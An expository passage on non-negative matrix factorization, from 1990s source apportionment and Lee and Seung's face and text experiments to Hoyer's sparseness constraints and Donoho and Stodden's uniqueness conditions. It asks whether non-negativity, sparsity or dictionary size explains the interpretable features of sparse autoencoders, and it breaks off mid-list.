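# Non-negative codes and interpretable parts, from matrix factorization to sparse autoencoders

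## Factorization, sign, sparsity and dictionary size

Matrix factorization is a family of methods that describe a large collection of data vectors as mixtures of a shared set of directions. Analysts have used it to find topics in documents and materials on the ground in hyperspectral images, which record light at a hundred or more wavelengths. Interpretability researchers now use it to look for concepts inside neural networks. One version, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), can add directions together but cannot subtract them. When applied to photographs of faces, NMF returns eyes, noses and lips, and its users have long attributed this to the ban on subtraction.

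Like non-negative matrix factorization, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates data as a weighted sum of learned directions. An SAE is a small neural network, and its data are a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Most SAEs also use only non-negative coefficients, but they combine only a few directions at a time, from a dictionary that can contain millions. People often find the resulting directions interpretable, and it is hard to say whether non-negativity, sparsity or dictionary size is responsible.

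### One equation and its freedom

Take n data vectors of d numbers each and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix A. A factorization looks for two matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ ZY

Z is the dictionary, and each of its k columns is a direction, also called an atom or feature. Y is the code, and its j-th column holds the k coefficients that determine how much of each direction goes into data vector j. "Close" usually means a small sum of squared differences between the entries of A and those of ZY. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) sorts the classical methods by what they assume about the two factors. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) does the same for methods that extract visual concepts from image classifiers, and its scheme can also include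 the SAE.

The equation alone cannot identify meaningful directions. For any invertible k-by-k matrix Q, (ZQ)(Q⁻¹Y) = ZY, so ZQ is another dictionary that fits the data exactly as well as Z. If a method chooses a more readable dictionary than the alternatives, the reason must be the extra requirements it imposes.

A picture of four pixels, two on top and two below, is enough to show what a requirement on sign does. Let the brightness values be (3, 3, 1, 1). One dictionary holds a fully lit picture and a lit bottom half:

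(3, 3, 1, 1) = 3·(1, 1, 1, 1) − 2·(0, 0, 1, 1)

Another holds a lit top half and a lit bottom half:

(3, 3, 1, 1) = 3·(1, 1, 0, 0) + 1·(0, 0, 1, 1)

Both versions rebuild the picture perfectly, using two directions with nonzero coefficients. In the first, the coefficient 3 on "fully lit" is misleading by itself because the other term removes most of that light from the bottom half. In the second, whatever a coefficient adds stays in the picture, so a reader can interpret the coefficients one at a time. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) draws this contrast between NMF and principal component analysis, whose components combine by cancelling positive and negative entries.

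The vectors that a dictionary can produce with non-negative coefficients form a cone, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses that word for SAE reconstructions. The first dictionary's cone contains only pictures whose bottom half is at least as bright as the top. The example lies outside this cone, so the first dictionary can't reconstruct it exactly with a non-negative code.

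A non-negative code prevents cancellation only if the dictionary is also non-negative. If dictionary entries may be negative, replacing (0, 0, 1, 1) with (0, 0, −1, −1) gives the first reconstruction the coefficients 3 and 2, which are both positive, but the same cancellation remains. An SAE's dictionary, unlike NMF's, generally has negative entries, which is already a reason not to apply the old argument about faces directly to language models.

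### Three properties that tend to arrive together

A non-negative code has coefficients that are zero or positive, while a signed code may also have negative ones. A code is sparse if only a few coefficients are nonzero for any one data vector. In the NMF literature, "sparse" can also describe a dictionary in which each direction has mostly zero entries, as the top-half picture does. A dictionary is overcomplete if the number of directions, k, is greater than the number of dimensions, d.

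Non-negativity, sparsity and overcompleteness do not imply one another. In the plane, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) is not overcomplete. It gives the vector (3, 2) the code (3, 2), which is non-negative but not sparse, and the vector (0, −4) the code (0, −4), which is sparse but has a negative entry. Adding a third direction, (1, 1), makes the dictionary overcomplete, and (3, 2) can then be written as 4·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) − 1·(1, 1), with a code that is neither sparse nor non-negative.

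In real data the three are harder to separate. Banning negative coefficients also produces zeros, because a coefficient stops at zero when the best fit would push it below. Gillis derives this from the conditions that any solution of NMF must satisfy, under which either an entry is zero or the derivative of the error with respect to it is zero. Fel and colleagues factorized the last layer of three image classifiers and scored the sparsity of the codes, with higher scores for more zeros. Principal component analysis scored 0.00, k-means 0.95, and NMF between 0.44 and 0.68. So anyone who finds NMF's directions more readable than principal components is comparing methods that differ in sparsity as well as in sign.

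A larger dictionary can allow more than one non-negative code for the same vector. With the three directions above, the vector (1, 1) is either one unit of the third direction or one unit of each of the other two. The first code is sparser, so a sparsity criterion selects it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that a decomposition has many equivalent solutions without sparsity, but that if each example tends to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations of the coordinates would destroy that pattern, so the data determine the right coordinates.

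Any signed code over k directions can be rewritten as a non-negative code over 2k directions by adding the opposite of each direction to the dictionary. A negative coefficient on one direction then becomes a positive coefficient on its opposite.

### Six methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and ranks them by the amount of variation. No other dictionary of the same size gives a smaller squared reconstruction error. The codes can contain both positive and negative coefficients, and normally every coefficient is nonzero.

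Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding a linear representation whose coefficients are statistically independent. The standard tutorial is *Independent Component Analysis* by Hyvärinen and Oja (2000). ICA puts no restriction on sign, and in its classical form it has as many directions as dimensions.

K-means clustering sorts the data into k groups and represents each vector by the average of its group. In factorization terms, each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This is as sparse as a nonzero code can be, but a vector that mixes two concepts has to be assigned to just one of them.

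NMF requires the data, the dictionary and the code all to be non-negative. Semi-NMF requires this only of the code, so the dictionary, and therefore the data, can have entries of any sign. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms* (2014) formulates semi-NMF as minimizing the squared error under that one constraint. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) developed it in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, considering its relation to k-means and what that relation means for interpretation.

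An SAE learns a function that computes the code, while the other methods usually solve for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A decoder then multiplies each dictionary direction by its coefficient in the code and adds up the results, plus a constant vector. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The team trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million hidden units, or latents, on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token (a word or piece of a word).

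| Method | Sign of the code | Zeros in the code | Directions against dimensions | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | signed | practically none | at most as many | perpendicular directions |
| ICA | signed | no requirement | equal in the classical form | any sign |
| k-means | non-negative | all coefficients but one | free choice, usually fewer | averages of groups |
| NMF | non-negative | no requirement, but common | usually fewer | non-negative |
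| Semi-NMF | non-negative | no requirement | usually fewer | any sign |
| SAE | non-negative in most designs | nearly all coefficients | usually many more | any sign |

### Neurons as a dictionary

Language models of the current kind are transformers. They carry a vector for each token from layer to layer, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Part of what it adds comes from the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the block, leaving out constant terms, as

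MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

Here h is the incoming vector. Neuron i takes the dot product of h with its input vector kᵢ, and the nonlinear function σ turns the result into the neuron's activation aᵢ. The block multiplies each neuron's output vector vᵢ by aᵢ and sums the results over all its neurons.

Whether an activation can be negative depends on σ. The original transformer used ReLU, so its MLP activations were zero or positive. Many later models use GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For x = −1 this gives about −0.16, which is close to the function's minimum. In gated blocks such as SwiGLU, which Llama 3 uses, each activation is the product of two numbers that the block computes from h with separate weights. One of these numbers can be any real number, so the product can be strongly negative.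 Plain NMF requires non-negative data, so Shafran and colleagues used semi-NMF instead.

In the formula for the MLP block, the neurons' output vectors are the directions of a dictionary and their activations are the coefficients of a code. In a ReLU model this code is non-negative, and the dictionary is overcomplete because an MLP block has several times more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. One might therefore hope that each neuron would represent one thing.

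Neurons in ReLU networks have non-negative activations, but like neurons in other networks, they are frequently polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first neuron is then active for both the first and third concepts, so examining it will not reveal a common theme. Superposition is easier in high-dimensional spaces than in this example because they have room for a great many almost perpendicular directions.

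A non-negative code over an overcomplete dictionary therefore does not guarantee readable directions. This is only weak evidence against the sign constraint, because training shaped those neurons to predict text, with no reward for describing anything in few terms, and because SAE dictionaries are far larger.

### What people mean by "interpretable"

In the loosest sense, a feature is interpretable if someone can say what it is about. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. In practice, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which the feature is most active and writes a label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects to requiring a label. It counts a latent as interpretable if a human can grasp its meaning intuitively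 and so tell activating examples from others, even if that meaning doesn't fit into a short phrase.

In a stricter sense, a feature is interpretable if its label predicts when it fires. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate the texts on which a feature was active, from 0 for an irrelevant feature to 3 for one that cleanly identifies the text. This detects features that fire on the wrong things, but not features that fail to fire when their concept is present. Shafran and colleagues instead started with the label. They had a model write five new sentences that expressed the labelled concept and five that did not, then checked whether the feature matched the first group better.

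If a direction d stands for the Golden Gate Bridge in the strictest, causal sense, then pushing the model along d, which is called steering, should make it write about the bridge. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to replace the hidden vector h with h + αd, where α sets the strength, let the model continue, and compare the text with what it would have written without steering.

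These tests can give different results. Shafran and colleagues report that their semi-NMF features detected concepts about as well as publicly available SAEs and were better at steering. A property could therefore make features easier to label without increasing their causal influence, or the reverse.

### Which property deserves the credit?

Explanations of why SAEs work often cite several properties together. For instance, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* attributes the greater specificity and interpretability of SAE latents to an overcomplete basis with sparse, non-negative coefficients, without specifying how much each property contributes.

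There are arguments for dictionary size, sparsity and non-negativity. In support of size, Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be before the concept gets its own feature. The argument from rotations supports sparsity. The record of NMF supports non-negativity, which is also the reason Shafran and colleagues give for expecting readable features from their method. *AbsTopK* (2025), however, treats the non-negativity constraint as a defect that splits a natural contrast such as male and female into two unrelated latents.

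Early comparisons do not isolate the effect of non-negativity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found by automated scoring that SAE features were more interpretable than directions from alternative methods, including ICA. But ICA differs from an SAE in the sign of the code, its sparsity and the number of directions, and any of these differences could explain the result. Newer work also casts doubt on the result itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work by Liu and Han in which ICA performs about as well as SAEs. Liu and Han attribute ICA's earlier poor results to unsuitable implementations. If their finding holds for classical ICA, which has a signed code and no more directions than input dimensions, then neither non-negativity nor a huge dictionary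 is necessary for this level of performance. To find out what non-negativity contributes, one would have to change the sign constraint while holding sparsity and dictionary size fixed.

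## Parts of faces and topics of text, 1994 to 2000

### Sources that cannot emit negative mass

Non-negative factorization began in environmental chemistry, where the factors had to be non-negative for physical reasons. Suppose chemists measure lead, bromine and chromium in air samples taken near a steel mill and a highway on which cars burn leaded petrol. Each sample contains particles from both sources. In the equation A ≈ ZY, a column of A holds the measurements for one sample, a column of Z holds the chemical composition of one source's emissions, and a column of Y holds the amount each source contributed to one sample. Hopke (2021), in *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*, uses this example and lists physical limits on any answer, including that a source can't contain a negative percentage of lead or emit a negative mass of particles.

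Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, made these limits part of the method. They divided each error by the estimated uncertainty of the measurement, so that precise measurements counted for more, and minimized the sum of squares while keeping both factors non-negative. Until then, the usual procedure was to run PCA and rotate the resulting directions to make them more plausible. Paatero and Tapper reported that often no rotation removes all the negative entries.

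A companion paper, *Analysis of daily precipitation data by positive matrix factorization* (Juntto and Paatero, 1994), applied the method to rain and snow from four Finnish monitoring stations. The strongest factor consisted mainly of sodium, chloride and magnesium, and Juntto and Paatero identified it as sea salt. This label can be checked because the composition of sea water is known. The factor's ratio of chloride to sodium was close to that of sea water at the coastal stations but lower inland.

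Hopke writes that non-negativity alone does not generally produce a unique solution, and he describes a software setting that analysts vary until the source profiles look physically realistic. In one study of Hong Kong aerosols, sulphate appeared in almost every factor. The researchers found this implausible and forced the sulphate down. These users required a correct answer to be non-negative, but they relied on chemistry to choose among the non-negative answers.

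### Strokes of handwritten digits

Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, then at Bell Laboratories, came to the same constraint from research on learning in neural networks. In their 1997 paper *Unsupervised Learning by Convex and Conic Coding*, they compared four ways of factorizing 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits from postal codes. Each digit had its own dictionary, and the dictionaries they displayed had 25 directions each.

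PCA produced directions with no obvious interpretation. Vector quantization with k-means produced blurry templates of whole digits. Conic coding, which is NMF with an upper limit on the dictionary entries, produced directions that looked like pen strokes. Convex coding also required the coefficients for each image to sum to one, and it produced templates of whole digits that were sharper than those from k-means.

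Convex and conic coding both use a non-negative dictionary and a non-negative code, but only conic coding found strokes. Convex coding also requires the coefficients to sum to one, so it can only blend its directions, and a blend of isolated strokes is too faint to make a digit. Conic coding doesn't have this constraint and can add strokes at full strength. Adding parts together therefore requires coefficients that are non-negative but free to vary in size.

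As Lee and Seung increased the number of directions, the strokes shrank until they were individual pixels. In digit recognition with 25 directions per digit, conic coding misclassified 6.8 percent of 2,007 test images, against 5.6 percent for convex coding and about the same for PCA. Lee and Seung attributed conic coding's higher error rate to strong remaining correlations among the coefficients, which it does not model.

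### Forty-nine pieces of a face

In October 1999 Lee and Seung published the experiment with faces in *Nature*, and Gillis dates the growing interest in NMF from that article. They used 2,429 frontal photographs, aligned by hand on a 19-by-19 pixel grid, so each face was a vector of 361 brightness values. They factorized the photographs with PCA, vector quantization and NMF, using 49 directions for each method. For NMF they started from random positive numbers and ran 500 rounds of updates, although most of the change came in the first 50.

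Each direction in this experiment has one entry per pixel, so it can be shown as a picture. Vector quantization gave 49 prototypes, each a whole face. PCA gave "eigenfaces"; some resembled distorted whole faces, and many had no obvious visual meaning. The NMF pictures were mostly blank outside a small region, and they included several versions of mouths, noses and other facial parts in different positions and shapes. NMF rebuilt a face by adding some of these pictures together.

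Both factors, the dictionary and the code, contained a large fraction of zeros, because each piece in the dictionary covered only part of the picture and no face used all the pieces. Lee and Seung's objective measured only how well the product ZY fitted the pixels and did not reward zeros.

### Two meanings of "lead"

For the second experiment, Lee and Seung counted words in 30,991 articles from the Grolier encyclopedia. They removed the 430 most common words, such as "the" and "and", and kept the next 15,276. Each column of A held the word counts of one article. NMF with 200 directions returned word lists that a reader can recognize as topics. One list had "supreme", "court", "justice" and "rights" near the top, another had "president", "congress" and "senate", and others dealt with flowering plants and with disease. The code for the article on the Constitution of the United States gave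 high weights to the court and president topics and no weight to plants or disease.

The word "lead" had a high frequency in two topics, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel", and the other with "person", "rules" and "law". The input recorded only how often "lead" appeared in each article, not which meaning it had. NMF could still divide the occurrences between two topics because a topic has to account for words that occur together, and articles containing "lead" and "copper" differ in the rest of their vocabulary from articles containing "lead" and "law".

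Lee and Seung gave reasons to expect vector quantization and PCA to do worse on text. Vector quantization assigns only one topic to each article, while PCA uses every topic for every article and allows negative amounts. However, they printed no topics from either method for comparison. The example of "lead" does not distinguish the methods either, since "lead" could be a frequent word in both a k-means cluster of metallurgy articles and one of law articles.

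### The argument from addition

Lee and Seung argued that many eigenfaces are hard to interpret because positive and negative terms cancel. NMF allows only additive combinations, so no direction can cancel another. If the reconstruction is accurate, each direction used must therefore correspond to something present in the data. They considered additive combination compatible with the intuitive idea of combining parts to form a whole. They added that the pixels of a part tend to be active together when the part is present, which gives NMF a pattern to learn from.

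One can state the secure part of this argument exactly. The reconstruction of pixel i in face j is a sum of non-negative terms,

(ZY)ᵢⱼ = Zᵢ₁Y₁ⱼ + Zᵢ₂Y₂ⱼ + … + ZᵢₖYₖⱼ

and no term in such a sum can be larger than the total. If the total is close to the true brightness, then no direction contributes noticeably more light to any pixel than the photograph contains there. PCA offers no such guarantee.

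Lee and Seung also drew a parallel with the brain. A neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical pulses it sends per second, is never negative, and a synapse (a connection between neurons) either excites or inhibits and does not switch between the two. They proposed that these constraints might help the brain develop sparse, parts-based representations, but they ran no experiment to test this.

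### The multiplicative updates

The face experiment used a measure of fit based on a statistical model of pixel noise. Lee and Seung wrote that the choice of measure mattered less than the constraint, and that squared error gave similar results. A year later, Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a simple procedure for each of the two measures. For squared error, the procedure alternates between two updates:

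Y ← Y ∘ (ZᵀA) / (ZᵀZY)

Z ← Z ∘ (AYᵀ) / (ZYYᵀ)

The superscript T turns rows into columns, while ∘ and the slash multiply and divide entry by entry. In the update for Y, the numerator measures how strongly each direction overlaps with the data, and the denominator measures its overlap with the current reconstruction. A coefficient grows if its direction overlaps more with the data than with the reconstruction, and shrinks if it overlaps less.

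These updates cannot produce a negative number, because all the matrices start with non-negative entries and the rules only multiply, add and divide them. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each entry in the direction that reduces the error, can subtract too much and make an entry negative. Lee and Seung showed that their rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, chosen so that the update simplifies to multiplying the entry by a non-negative factor.

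For an example, take the four-pixel picture from the previous section and keep one pixel from each half, so that it becomes (3, 1), with a bright top and a dim bottom. Add a second picture, (1, 3). For the dictionary, use the fully lit picture (1, 1) and the lit bottom half (0, 1), and start with every coefficient at 1. With a semicolon between the rows of a matrix:

A = [3, 1; 1, 3], Z = [1, 0; 1, 1], Y = [1, 1; 1, 1]

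The reconstruction ZY is [1, 1; 2, 2], and its squared error is 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6. The update for Y needs two products:

ZᵀA = [4, 4; 1, 3] and ZᵀZY = [3, 3; 2, 2]

Dividing the first by the second, entry by entry, gives the factors [4/3, 4/3; 1/2, 3/2]. Every coefficient was 1, so these are also the new coefficients. The amount of "lit bottom half" has fallen from 1 to 1/2 in the first picture, whose bottom is dim, and risen to 3/2 in the second. The squared error is now about 3.61.

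Updating Z in the same way multiplies its entries by [3/2, 9/8; 6/7, 30/31] and lowers the error to about 2.56. The factor 9/8 applies to the entry for the top pixel of the "lit bottom half" direction. It is greater than one because raising that entry would improve the fit, but the entry is zero, so multiplying it leaves it at zero.

The proof that the error never rises works on one data vector at a time and treats half its squared error as a function F of the code. Lee and Seung constructed a simpler function G that equals F at the current code and is at least as large as F everywhere else. Moving to the minimum of G cannot raise the error, because F there is at most G, and G there is at most its value at the current code, where it equals F. F is awkward to minimize because the best value of one coefficient depends on the others. In G the coefficients do not interact, so the best value of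 each can be found separately, and the formula for that value is the update rule.

What remains is to show that G is never below F. Apart from a positive constant, the gap between them is a sum over pairs of directions i and j of terms of the form

(ZᵀZ)ᵢⱼ · yᵢ · yⱼ · (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

where y is the current code and sᵢ is the proportional change in coefficient i. The squared factor can't be negative, and the other factors can't be negative if the dictionary and the code aren't. The proof thus uses both halves of the NMF constraint, and it does not carry over as it stands to a dictionary with entries of any sign.

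*Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) credits Daube-Witherspoon and Muehllehner with showing part of this result in 1986, namely that updating one factor by this rule, with the other fixed, never increases the error.

Lee and Seung also claimed that repeated updates are guaranteed to reach a locally optimal factorization, one that no small permitted change can improve. A falling error does not prove this, because the error can level off before the factorization reaches such a point. In the worked example, the entry stuck at zero prevents an improvement that the constraint would allow. Starting from strictly positive numbers helps, but a computer can round a very small entry to zero, and the updates then cannot change it. Lin noted in *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*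 (2007) that nobody had proved convergence even to a stationary point, a weaker property than local optimality. Gillis describes a simple repair, resetting a zero entry to a small positive number whenever increasing it would reduce the error.

### Where the zeros come from

The same two pictures show when a coefficient stops at zero, the edge of the allowed region. With the original dictionary fixed, the best signed code for (3, 1) is 3 and −2, which rebuilds the picture exactly. If the coefficients can't be negative, the best code is 2 and 0, with a squared error of 2.

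For the other picture, (1, 3), the best signed code is 1 and 2. Both numbers are positive, so the non-negativity constraint changes nothing and the code has no zeros. Zeros appear only where the unconstrained solution would have subtracted something.

Gillis (2017), in *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, puts the conditions behind these zeros into symbols, for minimizing a function f over non-negative numbers x₁, x₂, …:

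xᵢ ≥ 0, ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0, and xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes as xᵢ increases. In the code (2, 0), the first coefficient is positive and its rate is zero, while the second coefficient is zero and its rate is positive. With 49 directions, there are many chances for a coefficient to be zero, as the second one is here. If the signs of 49 unconstrained coefficients were as random as coin tosses, the chance that all of them were positive would be about one in 560 trillion. Actual signs are not that random, but a best code with no zeros would still be unusual.

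The multiplicative updates approach these zeros gradually. In the example, the second coefficient for (3, 1) goes from 1 to 0.5, then to about 0.27 and 0.14, and roughly halves at every later step. In exact arithmetic, it never reaches zero.

Zeros in the data have a similar effect. If an article never uses the word "copper", any topic that contains "copper" and has positive weight in the article adds some of the word to the reconstruction, and no other topic can remove it. An exact fit therefore requires either the topic's weight in that article or its entry for "copper" to be zero. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) uses this relationship by making the data matrix sparser before factorizing it, to get sparser factors and fewer alternative solutions.

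Most word counts are zero. The face data also contained zeros, because Lee and Seung scaled the pixels to a mean and standard deviation of 0.25 and then set negative values to zero. Any pixel more than one standard deviation darker than the mean became zero. Some of the sparsity in both experiments may come from the data and their preparation, so the same constraint might produce less sparsity on data without zeros.

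### The argument as it stood in 2000

By 2000, Lee and Seung had proved that the updates keep entries non-negative and never increase the error. The non-negativity constraint also prevents cancellation and tends to produce zeros, both of which can be shown with short arguments. But none of this implies that the directions will be parts.

Vector quantization shows that non-negativity alone does not produce parts. Its prototypes are averages of photographs, so they have no negative entries, and its code consists of zeros and a single 1. The 49 whole faces that it returned therefore satisfy every constraint of NMF, and they too are free from cancellation. Something else must lead NMF to parts such as noses, and the obvious candidate is accuracy. A prototype can accurately reconstruct only faces that resemble it as a whole, while a nose can help reconstruct any face with a similar nose. Gillis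 similarly explains that a few basis images have to reconstruct a large number of faces, so they should be local features that many faces share.

On this account the parts depend on the size of the dictionary. With 361 directions, NMF could fit the photographs perfectly by making each direction a single pixel. With 2,429, it could also store each face whole and give each photograph a code that is 1 for its own face and 0 everywhere else. Both solutions are non-negative and have no reconstruction error, but neither has a direction for just a nose or a mouth. The strokes that shrank to pixels in 1997 had already shown the tendency toward the first solution. Noses and mouths appeared with 49 directions, which were too few for either solution.

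The claim that NMF finds meaningful parts rested mainly on two datasets and the earlier digits. The faces suited the method because manual alignment had put every mouth in nearly the same place. Lee and Seung judged the results by eye and reported no measurement of how part-like a direction was. They also had no known answer, such as the composition of sea water, to check the results against.

The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the code's sign, because the three methods differ in how sparse their codes are. A method with signed but sparse codes would have helped to separate the two properties, but the experiment did not include one. Lee and Seung did discuss a variant of ICA that makes the basis images, rather than the coefficients, as independent as possible. It yields local images without any sign constraint, although it combines all of them, with cancellation, to rebuild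 each face. Local directions can therefore arise without non-negativity. Lee and Seung noted that this variant's code is not sparse, and they called sparseness in both factors crucial for a parts-based representation.

Lee and Seung were more cautious about NMF than its later reputation suggests. They did not expect it to find parts in every collection of images, and thought it would likely fail on objects photographed from very different angles and objects with many moving joints. They thought these cases would need models with several layers, where non-negativity might help, but they did not claim it would be enough. Other researchers soon found collections of faces from which NMF recovers whole faces, and Donoho and Stodden worked out conditions under which the factorization is unique and its directions are the true parts.

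## When non-negativity does and does not give parts, 2001 to 2013

### Whole faces under the same constraint

Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, added a constraint to NMF that pushes each direction toward a small region of the image. Ordinary NMF had given them whole faces on the ORL database, whose face photographs are less carefully aligned than those in Lee and Seung's *Nature* article. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, reran NMF on both collections and confirmed that it gives noses and mouths on Lee and Seung's photographs but whole faces on the ORL photographs.

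Hoyer reports that Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to alignment. This is plausible because NMF compares images pixel by pixel. If one face sits three pixels to the left of another, a direction that fits the first nose partly covers the second person's cheek, so many faces can no longer share it. But Hoyer compared two different collections and did not deliberately misalign the first, so other differences between them could also matter.

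NMF also failed on small patches of natural scenes. Hoyer filtered the patches so that each pixel represented contrast, which can be positive or negative, and then put the positive and negative parts into separate channels to make the data non-negative. Researchers expect a good dictionary for such patches to contain edges and lines at various angles, which the early visual system also responds to, but NMF produced round blobs.

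### Sparseness of the dictionary and of the code

Hoyer's remedy was to let the user decide how sparse each factor should be. For a vector x with n entries, he defined

sparseness(x) = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

where L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four entries, √n is 2 and the formula reduces to 2 − L1/L2. For the picture with a lit top half, (1, 1, 0, 0), L1 is 2 and L2 is about 1.41, so the sparseness is 0.59. For (3, 3, 1, 1), L1 is 8 and L2 is about 4.47, which gives 0.21. A vector with a single nonzero entry scores 1, and a vector with four equal entries scores 0.

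The measure describes how concentrated a vector is, not how many zeros it has. For example, (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has no zeros but scores 0.97.

Hoyer's algorithm takes a small step that reduces the reconstruction error, then replaces each constrained vector with the nearest non-negative vector that has the required sparseness. A constraint on the dictionary applies to the pixels of each direction. A constraint on the code applies to each direction's coefficients across all the images, so that the direction contributes much to only a few of them. Hoyer gives the example of a doctor who believes that most diseases are rare but that each can cause many symptoms, and who should therefore make the code sparse but not the dictionary.

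| Images | Constraint besides non-negativity | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Seung's faces | none | parts of faces |
| Lee and Seung's faces | dictionary sparseness 0.8 | parts of faces |
| Lee and Seung's faces | dictionary sparseness 0.2 | spread over the face |
| Lee and Seung's faces | code sparseness 0.8 | whole faces |
| ORL faces | none | whole faces |
| ORL faces | dictionary sparseness raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | change from whole faces to parts |
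| Natural scenes | none | round blobs |
| Natural scenes | code sparseness 0.85 | edges and lines |

Both factors are non-negative in every row, so the sign constraint cannot explain why some rows have parts and others don't. On faces, sparseness in the dictionary and sparseness in the code had opposite effects. A direction that may cover only a few pixels has to be local, so a face needs many of them. If each direction may appear in only a few images, each image is built from fewer directions, and each has to cover more of the face. The whole faces in the fourth row resembled those from vector quantization, which has the sparsest code possible. Sparse autoencoders also require a sparse code and leave the dictionary dense, so their training does not require parts in Lee and Seung's sense.

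The ORL result is partly true by construction, because an image whose brightness is concentrated in a few pixels can't show a whole face. But the constraint doesn't require those pixels to be close together or to form a recognizable feature, and Hoyer found that the exact level of sparseness made little difference. He noted that his projection step would also work for signed vectors, but all his experiments used non-negative factors. They show that sparseness matters for non-negative factors, but not whether signed factors with the same sparseness would give different results.

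### Many cones around the same data

There is a more basic reason not to expect parts from NMF every time: the same data can have several exact non-negative factorizations. The two-pixel pictures (3, 1) and (1, 3) have at least these:

| Dictionary | Code of (3, 1) | Code of (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| (5, 1) and (1, 5) | 7/12 and 1/12 | 1/12 and 7/12 |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

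The first dictionary consists of single pixels and the last of whole pictures, and NMF has no reason to prefer any of the three.

An invertible matrix Q again links the alternatives, turning Z into ZQ and Y into Q⁻¹Y. To get from the first dictionary to the second:

Q = [5, 1; 1, 5] and Q⁻¹ = (1/24) · [5, −1; −1, 5]

Q⁻¹ has negative entries, but Q⁻¹Y doesn't, because every coefficient in Y is large enough to stay non-negative after the subtraction. If the first picture's coefficients were (3, 0) instead of (3, 1), the second would become −1/8, and the non-negativity constraint would rule out this Q. Zeros in the factors block such replacements. A Q that only reorders or rescales the directions is always allowed. These changes don't affect what a direction depicts, so mathematicians ignore them when they call a factorization unique.

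*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) describes this geometrically. It treats each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. A dictionary fits the data exactly with a non-negative code if its cone contains all the points. With two pixels, the cone is a wedge, and any wedge that contains the rays from the origin through (3, 1) and (1, 3) fits the two pictures. If the dictionary may have negative entries, the wedge can open to any angle short of a straight line, so a non-negative code alone never singles out one dictionary. NMF also requires the dictionary to be non-negative, which keeps the wedge inside the quarter of the plane where both pixels are non-negative. With more pixels, the corresponding region is the positive orthant.

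NMF therefore looks for a cone that fits between the data and the walls of the orthant. A point lies on a wall when one of its pixels is exactly zero. If every pixel in every image is strictly positive, no data point touches a wall, and many cones fit in the gap. So a unique answer requires zeros in the data. The zeros that Lee and Seung introduced when preparing their photographs may also have narrowed the range of possible answers.

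The data do not have to fill the whole orthant. With three pixels, they could instead fill a round cone whose axis runs along (1, 1, 1) and which is just wide enough to touch the three walls, along (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Donoho and Stodden proved that the only cone generated by three directions that contains these data and stays within the walls is the orthant itself. NMF must then return the three single pixels, even though no image in the data shows one pixel lit alone. Touching the walls is not enough, because if the data were only the three points of contact, those points could themselves be the dictionary.

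### The swimmer and its torso

Donoho and Stodden then described a kind of image collection for which the parts should be the only answer. The images show P parts, each of which can take A positions, and they obey the following rules:

1. Every image is a sum of non-negative pieces, and each piece shows one part in one position.
2. Every piece has a pixel of its own that no other piece lights up. This is separability.
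3. The collection contains all the combinations of positions, A to the power P of them.

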